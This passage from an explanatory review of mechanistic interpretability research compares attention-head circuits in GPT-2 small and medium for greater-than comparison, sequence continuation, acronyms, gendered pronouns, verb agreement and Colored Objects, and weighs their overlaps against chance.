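| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | above 32 | Answers above 32 | Partly, 67.8% recovered |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | below 32 | Answers above 32 | Yes, over 90% recovered |
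| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | below 32 | Answers above 32 | Yes, over 90% recovered |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | above 32 | Answers 32 | No |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" | below 32 | Spreads its answers around 32 | No |

For the number sequence in the third row, MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7, which in turn relies on heads 6.1 and 7.11. With these three components added, the circuit recovered 90.3%. This version has nine heads, seven of them from the original circuit.

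The fourth and fifth rows are the best evidence that the circuit causes the behaviour. On these prompts, a preference for larger numbers is a mistake. When Hanna and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's components, the answers improved. They found that GPT-2 small used the same circuit on lists of random years from one century, where no order is correct. After a short list, the model mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. This preference faded as the list grew, and was gone when the list contained about 20 years.

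The circuit is also inactive on some prompts where it would help. "1732 is smaller than 17" requires the same comparison as the original task, but the model repeats the 32 and relies on an entirely different set of heads and MLP layers. The circuit therefore seems to depend on phrasing as much as on the need for a comparison. Hanna and colleagues placed it between memorisation and general arithmetic. The MLP layers could hold a table of which years follow which, and the model cannot do "less than" or find the next number in an evenly spaced series. But the model uses the same table, if it is one, for prompts about wars and prices and for number lists.

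Nainani and colleagues describe these prompt comparisons as mostly qualitative, and Hanna and colleagues describe them similarly. All the prompts also keep the original format, which repeats the first digits of a year and has the model supply the rest. The results show that the circuit works across topics, but provide little evidence about numbers in other formats.

### Which heads are on the list

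In their text, Hanna and colleagues list the seven heads as 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, but two of their figure captions instead name 7.11 and 8.10. The discrepancy affects the overlap with the indirect-object circuit, where 8.10 is an S-inhibition head.

The captions are almost certainly wrong. The paper's appendix describes 7.11 as a head that the original circuit lacks. Hanna and colleagues' conference poster also lists 7.10 and 8.11, and Chen and colleagues used the seven heads from the text.

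The poster adds an eighth head, 6.1, which in the paper belongs only to the extended circuit for the number sequence. The poster lists that sequence among the behaviours the circuit supports, which may be why it includes 6.1, but that would not explain why it leaves out 7.11.

### Overlap with the indirect-object circuit

Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also in the 26-head indirect-object circuit, where Wang and colleagues classify them as induction heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces the indirect-object task through learned features instead of whole heads, and also connects 5.5 and 6.9 with induction and 8.10 with S-inhibition.

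Seven heads drawn at random from 144 would share 7 × 26 / 144, or about 1.3, with the indirect-object circuit. They would share two or more in about 37% of draws. The other versions of the list lead to similar conclusions:

| Version of the greater-than circuit | Heads | Shared heads | Expected by chance | Random draws that share at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the paper | 7 | 5.5, 6.9 | 1.3 | 37% |
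| Poster, with 6.1 | 8 | 5.5, 6.9 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Captions, with 7.11 and 8.10 | 7 | 5.5, 6.9, 8.10 | 1.3 | 11% |
| Full circuit, with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | 10 | 0.1, 5.5, 6.9 | 1.8 | 26% |

A fairer baseline draws the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads. For the seven heads in the text, the expected overlap is then 1.4, and 43% of draws share two or more heads. If the random heads can come from any layer, leaving the eight backup heads out of the indirect-object circuit lowers the expected overlap to 0.9 and the share of draws with two or more to 21%. In all of these versions, chance could easily produce the observed overlap.

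Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, wrote that the two circuits have "essentially no overlap in specific behaviors and heads". They used the pair to show that two circuits don't automatically have much in common. The claim is reasonable for the circuits as a whole, which share two of the 31 heads found in either, a Jaccard index of 0.06. The original greater-than circuit and its extension for number sequences share seven of nine, an index of 0.78. But the two shared heads make up 29% of the smaller circuit in Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's pair, so their claim is too strong if it means that no head belongs to both.

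The chance calculation also cannot distinguish a modest amount of real sharing from luck. One circuit has only seven heads, so four of them would have to be shared before the overlap became rare in random draws (about 2%).

The calculation also covers only heads. Wang and colleagues didn't search for MLP layers, so the indirect-object circuit lists none, but the two tasks may still share some. The first MLP layer is a candidate, since it is part of the full greater-than circuit and the indirect-object task also depends on it.

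The function of the shared heads is more informative than their number. Both are induction heads, and the greater-than prompt contains the pattern that induction heads complete. The token "17" occurs twice, and "32" follows its first occurrence. At the second "17", an induction head should attend to "32" and raise its logit, which matches what Hanna and colleagues observed in the circuit's heads. In the indirect-object task, later heads instead use the output of these two heads as a pointer.

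The repeated century is therefore a plausible reason that the greater-than circuit includes induction heads. The statistics are weaker evidence. Seven heads drawn at random would include at least two of the four induction heads about 1% of the time, or 8% if drawn from the same layers, but this calculation tests induction heads only because they were already known to be shared. A more direct test would use prompts that call for a larger number without repeating any digits. In every prompt that Hanna and colleagues tried, the first digits of the answer had already appeared.

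## Continuing numbers, number words and months

GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "Anna born in 2. Paul born in 3. Lucy born in 4. Mark born in 5. Jane born in" with the next number, "6". It also continues sequences of number words ("two", "three") and months ("February", "March"). Lan and Barez (2023) found a circuit for each of the three tasks and compared them in *Discovering and Interpreting Shared Components for Sequence Continuation Tasks*. The conference version is *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan and colleagues, 2024).

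Lan and Barez kept the prompts and the search method the same and changed only the kind of sequence, so their circuits are easier to compare with each other than the indirect-object and greater-than circuits are.

### How the search worked

Lan and Barez used 1,536 prompts per task, with numbers from 1 to 12 to match the months. For the contrast prompts, they replaced each sequence with random members of the same kind, such as 8, 1, 4, so that there was no order to continue. The metric is the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last one, here "6" minus "5", so a head can help by raising "6" or by lowering "5".

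The search starts with the whole model and moves from the last layer to the first, ablating one component at a time. If at least 80% of the original logit difference remains, the component stays out; otherwise it is restored. The next pass runs from the first layer to the last, and the passes alternate until one removes nothing. Lan and Barez then pruned the connections similarly, using path patching and the same threshold.

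This procedure can produce more than one circuit. If two heads can replace each other, the search can remove whichever it tries first, but must then keep the other. Lan and Barez found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well on the same task. They reported that the most important heads appeared in most of these circuits, whatever the method, metric or dataset, and they placed little importance on the other heads.

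### Eight heads in all three circuits

The numerals circuit has 14 heads, the number-word circuit 19 and the months circuit 13. Together they contain 23 different heads. Eight of these are in all three circuits: 0.1, 4.4, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.11, 8.8 and 9.1.

| Pair of circuits | Shared heads | Jaccard index | Expected from random draws in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | 13 | 0.65 | 3.5 |
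| Numerals and months | 8 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Number words and months | 10 | 0.45 | 2.8 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain this overlap. Even the circuits for numerals and months, which overlap least, share eight heads, and sets of heads drawn at random from the same layers would do so only about twice in a million tries.

Lan and Barez also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with everything outside it ablated. The table gives the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained:

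| Circuit | Numerals task | Number-words task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |

Scores above 100% are possible because ablation also removes heads that make the right answer less likely. The numerals circuit lacks five of the months circuit's heads (0.5, 7.6, 7.10, 9.5 and 10.7), yet it continues months better than that circuit does. The model therefore doesn't need those five heads to continue months. The search kept them in the months circuit because it had already removed others, so the Jaccard index of 0.42 probably understates how much the two tasks have in common.

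The months circuit, however, keeps less than half of the performance on numerals. Lan and Barez suggested that continuing months requires fewer components.

### What the most important heads do

Five heads stand out in the ablations. In each cell below, the first figure is the performance lost when Lan and Barez removed the head from the task's circuit, and the second is the loss when they removed it from the full model.

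| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring members of a sequence | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| 7.11 | Carries information about the sequence to the end of the prompt | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| 9.1 | Writes the next member | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |
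| 1.5 | Links tokens of a similar kind | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |

Heads 1.5 and 4.4 attend from each number or month to earlier ones. They don't attend from names to other names, so they aren't general detectors of similar words. Lan and Barez describe 4.4 as more selective than 1.5, because it responds to numbers or months that are in sequence.

Head 7.11 receives the output of both. It mostly attends to the previous token, and Lan and Barez weren't sure what it contributes. It may put the members in order or detect where in the sentence the next member is due.

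Head 0.1 has large effects but doesn't seem specific to sequences. Lan and Barez think it responds to repetition in general, and every sentence in their prompts repeats words like "born in".

The loss from removing a head also depends on which other components are active. Removing 0.1 causes a 44% loss in the numerals circuit but only 5% in the full model, and the gap is similar for 9.1. Lan and Barez suggested that the full model has backup heads for numerals, similar to the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Head 7.11 is the only one whose removal causes a large loss in every test, between 42% and 62%.

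The proposed roles of most of these heads are based only on their attention patterns. The evidence for head 9.1 is stronger because three studies examined its output.

### Head 9.1 and successor heads

A successor head raises the logit of the next item in an ordered list, such as "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, and first saw them in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. Their test leaves out attention and asks what the head would write if it attended only to a given token:

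scores = MLP0(embedding of the token) × W_OV × output token table

A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. The test includes the first MLP layer, but it doesn't compute the successor. When Gould, Ong and colleagues read predictions from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after that layer, they got the successor less than 1% of the time. They typically got a word that completes a common phrase, such as "time" after "first".

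Lan and Barez tested head 9.1 more strictly, requiring the successor to be among the five highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary. The head passed for 91% of number words and 87% of the numerals from 1 to 97. An average head passed for 3% of those numerals.

The head failed on months. Given "August", its top three tokens were "ighth" (a word fragment), "eighth" and "ninth". It seems to treat the month as a position in a list. It was the only head that ever produced the next rank for a month, such as "third" for "February", and it did so in only 31% of cases.

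### Two heads that can name the next weekday

The earlier paper *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* (Gould, Ho and colleagues) found that head 9.1 scored the right month above the others for 11 of the 12 months. This is compatible with 9.1's worse result on the stricter test, because a head can score "September" above the other months while scoring "ninth" higher still.

Gould, Ho and colleagues mainly tested the model on completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and the six similar prompts for the other days. Head 9.1 was the only head that always scored the right day above the other six. Head 10.3 mostly copies the day in the prompt. That day is the wrong answer, but copying it raises the day tokens above irrelevant ones such as "tomorrow". When they replaced each head's output with an average over other sentences, replacing 10.3's did the most damage.

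To find out how little the task needs, they built a stripped-down version of the model:

1. The embeddings pass through MLP 0, with the heads in layer 0 switched off.
2. Heads 9.1 and 10.3 read the result, and are forced to attend only to the day.
3. MLP 9 processes the sum of their outputs, and the token table turns the result into a prediction.

This version got all seven weekdays and 11 of the 12 months right. For July, it answered "Aug" instead of "August". In a similar test on numbers up to 100, a simpler set-up completed 83 of 100 prompts, although the full model did badly on them.

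These results show that two heads and two MLP layers can do the task, but not that the full model does it this way. Head 9.1 normally gives only about 21% of its attention to the day and most of the rest to a marker at the start of the text. When Gould, Ho and colleagues left the model's structure alone and ablated every head except 9.1 and 10.3, the right answers had low probabilities. They had to put back heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8. Under a harsher ablation, they also needed a copying head such as 6.9.

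Heads 8.1, 8.6, 8.8 and 9.1 are also in both the numerals and number-word circuits. Head 10.3 is in none of the three sequence circuits, probably because of the metric. Lan and Barez subtract the logit of the last member, so a head that copies that member lowers the score.

Head 10.7, by contrast, belongs to the months circuit, where removing it lowers performance by 13%, but removing it improved the weekday predictions. According to *Copy Suppression*, a study of this head, 10.7 lowers the logits of tokens already in the text when earlier layers predict them. Lowering the logit of "April" after a sequence that ends in April would raise Lan and Barez's score even if the logit of "May" stayed the same.

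### Whether MLP 9 finds the next member

MLP 9 matters more than any single head for numerals and months. In Lan and Barez's appendix, ablating it in the full model reduces performance by 71% on numerals and 84% on each of the other tasks. They report a loss of more than 90% in the main text, but in the appendix only ablating MLP 0 has an effect that large, with a 96% loss on number words. MLP 0 probably matters because it acts as an extension of the embedding.

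Lan and Barez read off the most likely token after each MLP layer. In 99.7% of numeral prompts, 97.3% of month prompts and 90.9% of number-word prompts, it was the last member of the sequence after MLP 8 and the next member after MLP 9. They concluded that MLP 9 does more than head 9.1 to find the next member, and that 9.1 may only strengthen the answer or serve as a backup.

That conclusion is too strong, because the heads of layer 9 run between MLP 8 and MLP 9. The change could come from head 9.1, from MLP 9 or from both.

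Gould, Ho and colleagues separated the effects of head 9.1 and MLP 9 by comparing the residual stream just before and after MLP 9. On the weekday prompts, MLP 9 shifted the scores away from the given day and towards the next one. They interpreted this as a correction for heads that copy too strongly. If they are right, head 9.1 produces the successor, and MLP 9 helps it score highest by suppressing the item already in the prompt.

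### How far the shared heads do the same work

The case for a common function is strongest for numerals and number words. Their circuits share 13 heads, and in both, head 4.4 links the members of the sequence and head 9.1 writes the successor. The case is less clear for months. Head 4.4 attends to them in the same way, but head 9.1 mostly writes ranks, so a later component may have to turn "ninth" into "September". Lan and Barez left the search for such task-specific conversions to future work.

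Lan and Barez used the same sentence frames for all three tasks, which is a weakness. Heads that track the frame would be in all three circuits even if the model handled numbers and months separately. Head 0.1 probably tracks the frame, and 7.11 may too. Using different frames for each task would have tested whether the frames explain the overlap.

A shared head could also do unrelated things in different circuits. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. The successor head that Gould, Ong and colleagues studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, also completes acronyms.

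Lan and Barez also tried decreasing sequences and the alphabet, and found more differences from the three main tasks than similarities. The alphabet result is surprising if the shared heads handle ordered lists in general.

### Arithmetic results from Llama-2-7B

Lan and Barez also reported that removing sequence heads disrupts arithmetic, but they tested this only in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, because GPT-2 small can't complete many such prompts. They set the outputs of 80 to 90 heads from a sequence circuit to zero. The model then failed on 98% to 100% of the two-digit additions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 33% when they removed 100 random heads instead. For two-digit subtraction, the failure rates were 92% to 96% and 20%.

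All the prompts described involve numbers or the calendar, so the experiment can't show whether the heads are specific to such tasks or whether removing the heads damages the model more widely.

It also provides little evidence about GPT-2 small. Lan and Barez did find heads in Llama-2-7B that resemble 4.4 and 9.1, but similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) examined how several newer models compare two numbers. The circuits were alike within the Qwen family, but Llama and Gemma models did the task differently.

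### Links to the greater-than and indirect-object circuits

The sequence circuits share more heads with the seven-head greater-than circuit than chance would predict, but no more than expected with the indirect-object circuit:

| Sequence circuit | Shared with greater-than | Expected by chance | Shared with indirect-object | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 8.8, 9.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 8.6 | 2.5 |
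| Number words | 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.1, 5.8, 8.6, 9.7 | 3.4 |
| Months | 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 10.7 | 2.3 |

Hanna and colleagues' extended circuit for number lists matches even more closely. With heads 6.1 and 7.11, it contains four of the eight heads that all three sequence circuits share. Random heads from the same layers would include at least four of those eight in about 0.3% of draws. Repeated sentence frames can't explain this overlap, because Hanna and colleagues used different prompts and a different search method.

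In the greater-than circuit, head 9.1 feeds MLP 9. A successor head could plausibly help with that task if it favours later values in general. Given "78", the top three tokens for 9.1 are "79", "80" and "81". Gould, Ong and colleagues found that Pythia's successor head has a similar bias towards larger values.

The clearest link to the indirect-object circuit is head 0.1, which detects the repeated name in that circuit. Otherwise, the two kinds of task seem to depend on different heads. When Lan and Barez ran the indirect-object circuit on the three sequence tasks, with all 12 MLP layers left running, it scored between −7% and −16%, which means it ranked the last member of the sequence above the next one.

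## Acronyms, gendered pronouns and other short-prompt studies

The acronym circuit shares more heads with the indirect-object circuit than chance would predict, unlike the greater-than and sequence circuits. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced acronym prediction to eight attention heads, five of which are among the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit. Other researchers have studied how GPT-2 small chooses between "he" and "she" and how it makes verbs agree with their subjects, but the evidence for those circuits is weaker.

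### Predicting acronyms letter by letter

The task is to continue a phrase like "The Chief Executive Officer (" with "CEO". GPT-2 small could have memorised common acronyms, so García-Carrasco and colleagues made up 800 phrases, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", whose acronym is "WVZ". They chose words that GPT-2 splits into a capital letter and a remainder, and acronyms that it splits into three single letters. The model therefore has to predict three tokens in a row, and its input includes the earlier letters when it predicts the later ones.

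The acronym study's metric is the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters. This is stricter than the indirect-object metric because it always compares the right answer with the highest-scoring wrong letter. GPT-2 small averaged 2.22, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of the right letter over that wrong one.

To find out which heads carry which information, García-Carrasco and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", they used these contrast prompts:

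| What they changed | Contrast prompt | Heads that mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Current word | "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK" | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 |
| Previous words | "The Ego Icy Lender (CK" | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11, then 5.8, 8.11, 10.10 |
| Previous letters | "The Cane Knee Lender (BJ" | not broken down by head |

The four heads in the first row are the letter movers. They attend from the last token of the prompt to the capital of the next word and copy that letter into the prediction. Changing the current word could lower the logit difference by up to 5.

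To find the next word, the letter movers need information about how far the acronym has got. This comes directly from the letter just written and, by a longer route, from the previous words. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 attend roughly to the previous token and pass information from one capital to the next, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 bring it to the end of the prompt. The longer route matters less. Changing the previous words did less damage than changing the previous letters, and its effect was spread over many heads.

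The weights support the proposed role of the letter movers. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated what these heads would write if they attended only to a given capital letter. When that capital had a space before it, as at the start of a word, the four heads together clearly raised the score of the same capital without a space, which is the form the acronym needs. The pattern was faint for head 8.11 alone.

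When the model predicts the first letter, it has no previous letter to go by, so it must use another cue to find the right capital. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Swapping other heads' attention from those two capitals to the marker at the start of the text had a larger effect. Tokens near the start have few earlier tokens to attend to, so they usually give the marker more weight, and that weight can serve as a rough position signal. With both swaps in place, the model on average predicted the third letter where the first belonged.

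### How well the acronym circuit works alone

García-Carrasco and colleagues ablated every head and then restored the eight circuit heads one after another. With every head ablated, the logit difference was negative. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised it from about −1 to about 2 for the third letter. With all eight heads restored, the model performed at least as well as it did without ablation.

This looks better than the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit, but the acronym test was easier to pass. García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over the acronym prompts, and those averages still contain the information that an acronym is due. The prompts also all have the same layout, so the average at each token position still contains information about that position. This may be why the circuit works without most of the heads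 that carry the position signal, even though disturbing that signal changes the predicted letter.

The eight heads therefore explain the model's choice of letter better than they explain how it predicts that a letter comes next. García-Carrasco and colleagues found no relevant effect when they patched the MLP layers, which probably stayed active in the final test. They did not test completeness, so the circuit could be missing backup heads. They also suspected that some heads outside the circuit make the correct letter less likely, as the negative name movers do with the correct name. Leaving such heads out could explain why the circuit slightly outperformed the full model.

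### A preliminary circuit for gendered pronouns

GPT-2 small tends to complete "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Mathwin and colleagues studied this behaviour in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (2023), a hackathon entry that ranked first for mechanistic interpretability. They used ACDC, the search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, who described the result in an appendix to their own paper. The contrast prompts began with "That person" instead of a name.

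The circuit passes the name's gender along in three steps:

1. At "Dave", head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name. MLPs 3 and 5 are also important at this position.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name and copy information about it. MLP 7 then processes that information.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write the pronoun.

The final heads thus read the gender from "is", a word that has no gender itself. According to Conmy and colleagues, MLP layers matter more here than in the indirect-object task, and MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the output.

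Mathwin and colleagues checked that the heads attend to the positions this account requires, and used path patching to test the route through "is". Conmy and colleagues report no faithfulness score for the circuit, and their run used only 100 prompts of one basic form. The route is plausible, but the list of heads is much less certain than the lists for acronyms and indirect objects.

### Gender bias: three search methods on one behaviour

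Research on gender bias also concerns pronouns, but the clue is a profession instead of a name. GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to locate such biases by treating heads and neurons as mediators, the intermediate steps through which a word in the prompt affects the prediction.

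Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, compared this approach with two others on GPT-2 small. They combined 299 professions with 17 templates. In the contrast prompts, a word of the opposite gender replaced the profession, so "The nurse said that" became "The man said that". They then selected heads in three ways:

- **Causal mediation analysis** replaces one head's output at a time. It measures the relative change in the ratio p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun), and keeps the ten heads with the largest effects.
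- **ACDC** uses a cut-off of 0.01, measured as the change in the difference between the two pronouns' probabilities.
- **DiffMask+**, their own method, learns a mask over all 144 heads at once. The training favours masks that change the pronoun strongly, select few heads and leave the model's other predictions alone.

Five of the top ten heads were the same for all three methods. Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, but this alone can't explain the agreement, because three random sets of ten heads from the last four layers would share only 0.4 heads on average. The methods used the same prompts and replacement outputs, so the comparison shows only that the choice of search algorithm matters little once those are fixed.

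The choice of prompts seems to matter more. Vig and colleagues found the important heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggested this was because the earlier study used sentences that require the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Chintam and colleagues also replaced outputs only at the last token of the prompt, which favours late heads. In the pronoun circuit, heads 4.3 and 6.0 act at an earlier token, "is", so a search limited to the last token would miss them. It could also miss any heads that first move a profession's gender to "said".

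As a further test, Chintam and colleagues trained only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. If these heads cause the bias, training them should reduce it more than training ten other heads. The first three columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical version. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, and lower values are better in every column.

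| Part trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Ten random other heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

Training the selected heads worked better than training random ones on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences with more and less stereotypical wording, and slightly better on the original profession prompts. It worked slightly worse on WinoBias, which tests whom a pronoun refers to. Training random heads raised perplexity about as much as training the selected ones, so training the selected heads does less damage than training the whole model because it changes fewer parameters, not because they are the right heads.

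The paper reports identical scores for the ACDC heads and the mediation heads on every measure. Its overlap counts imply the two sets differ, so one row of scores may be a copying error.

Chintam and colleagues show the selected heads in a diagram but don't list them, so the overlap counts below exclude them. Any comparison with the indirect-object circuit would have to account for which layers the selected heads are in. The last four layers contain 15 of that circuit's 26 heads, so ten heads drawn at random from those layers would include about three from the circuit.

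### Verb agreement

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, looked for the heads that make GPT-2 small score "walks" above "walk" after "Alice", and "walk" above "walks" after "Alice and Bob". Africa ranked the heads by the effect of replacing their outputs, then went down the ranking and kept those that improved the circuit's accuracy. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right form scores above the wrong one, and random guessing gives 0.5. For harder prompts, Africa added more heads to the basic circuit.

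| Prompts | Heads | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Two names | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Pronoun as subject | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Introductory word, such as "Surprisingly" | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All of these combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

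The basic circuit performs almost as well as the full model, but this is weak evidence that it handles agreement. When the subject is a single name, the correct verb form is always singular, such as "walks", so heads that favoured the singular regardless of the subject would score perfectly. The prompts with two names are a better test, and even the enlarged circuit does little better than guessing on them. Africa was sceptical of conclusions drawn from these poor scores, because a greedy search can miss heads that work only in combination.

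The larger circuits score better but explain less. The last one contains 87% of the model's heads and still gets a fifth of the prompts wrong. The full model's accuracy on the simplest prompts is also uncertain, because Africa gives it as 0.63 in one table and 0.70 in another.

Africa names five heads that matter in every setting: 0.4, 0.8, 11.4, 11.6 and 11.7. Head 11.7 had the largest effect on the simplest prompts.

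### Overlap with the indirect-object and greater-than circuits

The table compares these lists with the indirect-object circuit and with the seven heads that Hanna and colleagues found for the greater-than task. The chance figures are based on heads chosen at random from the same layers.

| Circuit | Heads compared | Shared with indirect-object | Expected by chance | Random draws that share at least as many | Shared with greater-than | Expected by chance |
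|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 8 | 2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9, 10.10 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 8.11 | 0.4 |
| Gendered pronouns | 5 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 77% | none | 0.2 |
| Verb agreement | the 5 named | none | 1.1 | 100% | none | 0 |

Only the overlap between the acronym and indirect-object circuits is clearly larger than chance. They still share four heads when the eight backup name movers are excluded, and random draws produce that much overlap about 0.9% of the time. The full circuits have 8 and 26 heads, and their Jaccard index is 0.17, out of a possible 0.31 for circuits of those sizes.

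In the earlier layers, the acronym circuit shares more heads with the indirect-object circuit than chance would predict. Two of the four letter movers, 9.9 and 10.10, are also in the indirect-object circuit, but that circuit has so many late heads that 37% of random draws from the same layers would match at least that well. Of the other four acronym heads, three are shared, which would happen in only 0.2% of draws. Two of these three, 2.2 and 4.11, attend to the previous token in both tasks.

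These earlier heads have smaller effects on acronyms than the letter movers do, and García-Carrasco and colleagues describe the previous-token heads as part of a diffuse set. A different cut-off might have removed some of them from the list or added heads that are not in the indirect-object circuit. The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends partly on heads that contribute little to the task.

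*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found more sharing in the early layers, using an automatic method without contrast prompts. Zhang and colleagues ranked components by computing how small changes to each weight would affect the loss on a prompt, averaging the result over paraphrases, and looking for patterns common to all prompts for a task. Across twelve tasks on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, many kinds of tasks shared early attention heads, while late layers served narrower groups of related tasks. The researchers chose the possible groups in advance, so the method could not reveal any others.

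The acronym and greater-than circuits share one head, 8.11, and about 36% of random draws would share at least one. But 8.11 is the most important letter mover in the acronym circuit, and in both circuits it moves information from an earlier token to the end of the prompt.

The low overlaps for pronouns and verbs are weak evidence about how much those tasks share with others. Both lists of heads are short and poorly tested. All five named verb heads are in layers 0 and 11, and none of the greater-than circuit's seven heads are in those layers. Two of the verb heads also appear in the other new circuits. Head 11.4 is a letter mover, and head 0.4 processes the name in the pronoun circuit. Heads chosen at random from the same layers would produce these matches 25% and 17% of the time, respectively, so neither match is good evidence of a common mechanism.

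## Colored Objects: a direct test of reuse in GPT-2 medium

Most of the overlaps so far come from comparing lists of heads that researchers made for other purposes. Merullo and colleagues instead designed their study to test reuse. They used the same method to find the circuits for two tasks, and the circuits shared 78% of their heads. They then changed where four heads attended, which raised the model's accuracy on one of the tasks from 49.6% to 93.7%.

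### Why the study used a larger model

The two tasks were indirect object identification and Colored Objects, which Merullo and colleagues simplified from a task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks "What color is the pencil?" A solved example about other objects comes first, so that the model continues with a color.

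GPT-2 small performs poorly on Colored Objects, so the study used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16). This model still answers only 49.6% of the prompts correctly. It always names one of the three listed colours, and guessing among them at random would score 33%.

The 78% figure doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2 small. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium separately, so head 9.9 in one has no particular relation to head 9.9 in the other. Also, many of the heads in the study are in layers 12 to 19, which GPT-2 small doesn't have.

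Merullo and colleagues first had to find the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 medium, which preferred the right name on all 1,000 prompts. They found the same classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. The notable difference was head 19.1, a negative mover that attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. This helps the model, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely. Head 19.1 has the largest direct effect of any head on the task.

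### Where to attend and where not to attend

Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it. Each prompt also mentions a name or an object twice. The repeated name is the wrong answer, while the repeated object appears next to the right answer.

For the pencil question, the Colored Objects circuit works as follows:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it.
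2. At the end of the prompt, heads called content gatherers attend mainly to the second "pencil" and to the word "color". They pass on information about which object the question concerns.
3. This information enters the queries of the mover heads, which attend to "blue" and copy it into the prediction.

| | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt repeats | The wrong name | The object in question |
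| Detecting the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads, such as 6.4 and 9.3 |
| Directing the movers | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | Content gatherers 11.6, 11.7, 12.15 |
| Effect on the movers | Less attention to the repeated name | More attention to the right colour |
| Copying the answer | Movers such as 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 | The same movers, with different relative importance |
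| Negative mover 19.1 | Largest direct effect | About 1% of the logit difference |

To test the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues blocked their attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers, accuracy was about 50%. Blocking only the content gatherers' attention to the object was enough to cause the drop, while blocking their attention to the word "color" did not lower accuracy.

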